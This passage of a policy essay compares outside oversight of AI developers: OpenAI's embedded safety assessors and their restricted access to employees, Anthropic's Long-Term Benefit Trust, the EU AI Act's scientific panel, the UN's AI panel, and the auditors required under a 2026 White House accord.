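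Outside researchers have objected more to the limits on talking to employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

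That last restriction could do a lot of damage, because an unapproved employee who wants to warn the assessors has to accept that the company will find out. Three colleagues lost their jobs a month earlier in a dispute partly about contact with outsiders, so some employees will probably decide not to give a warning. Von Arx argues that employees show assessors their blind spots. The Hugging Face case supports this, because people at the company had seen odd behaviour that an assessor with a fixed list of documents might never have thought to ask about.

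OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. An OpenAI manager said the assessors would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which nobody forced on OpenAI, but insists that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

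Assessors may also have to wait before publishing. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September 2026 principles for outside assessment include time to fix problems before findings are published. Security researchers routinely give companies time to repair a flaw, since publishing it earlier would help attackers. A delay is harder to justify when the finding is that a safety test measured the wrong thing, because no attacker could use that and the model may be on sale in the meantime.

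None of these terms requires OpenAI to change a decision because of the assessors' findings. Weeks before the agreements, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. The assessments had barely begun by early December 2026, so it was too early for any record of whether their findings influenced OpenAI's decisions.

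### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said that the trustees would choose their own successors in consultation with the company, and that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust affects safety by choosing directors rather than by reviewing models, and it could in principle choose directors who complement one another.

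The company said it wanted its first five trustees to bring expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. This is closer to a plan for a varied group than anything OpenAI has said about its committee as a whole. But two of the five left within a year. One wanted to avoid possible conflicts with an outside employer's policy work. The other, Paul Christiano, left for the US government job that preceded his OpenAI appointment. Two rival developers turned to him for safety expertise, so the pool of suitable people is probably small. The trustees deliberate in private, so outsiders can't tell whether they have ever opposed the company's management.

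### Public panels

Public bodies tend to be more open about how they choose members. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Under Article 68, the Commission selects experts with up-to-date knowledge of AI who are independent of any AI provider. It must also ensure fair gender and geographical representation. Members must declare their interests publicly.

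These rules do more to remove conflicts of interest than to ensure that the members' combined knowledge covers the risks. They exclude current employees of AI developers, who often know the most about the newest systems. Balancing nationalities doesn't ensure that members have different blind spots, since researchers in Lisbon and Helsinki may have learned from the same papers. The Commission can still choose members whose knowledge is complementary, but the article doesn't require it to.

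If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The Commission may then use its powers to demand information or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request documents from a developer on its behalf. A member with a warning therefore has to persuade the panel first and then the Commission. If an alert needed broad support among the members, a lone specialist could easily fail to persuade the panel to send one.

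The United Nations has a larger and weaker panel. The General Assembly established it by resolution in August 2025 and appoints its 40 members on the Secretary-General's recommendation. Members serve in a personal capacity, and the selection must consider expertise, range of disciplines, geography and gender. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, so the panel must draw on at least 20 countries and 20 institutions. The limit on affiliations is a crude way to avoid the groups of near-duplicates in Kleinberg and Raghu's example, since people from different institutions may still have trained together.

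The panel's task is to summarise existing research, and it has no power over any developer. This makes its members relatively safe from pressure by AI companies but also unlikely to see an unreleased model or a failed test. They can usefully record disagreements only about the published evidence.

### Auditors under the White House accord

American developers will soon have another kind of reviewer, the outside auditor. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling commitments it made under a voluntary White House accord of September 2026, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

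Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the first auditors may start work without an agreed standard to audit against. Each company will also hire its own auditors, and an auditor who hopes to keep a client has a motive to soften criticism, much as a Bank of England outsider hoping for reappointment had a motive to look independent. A fixed term for auditors, or a rule requiring companies to explain dismissals publicly, would reduce that pressure.
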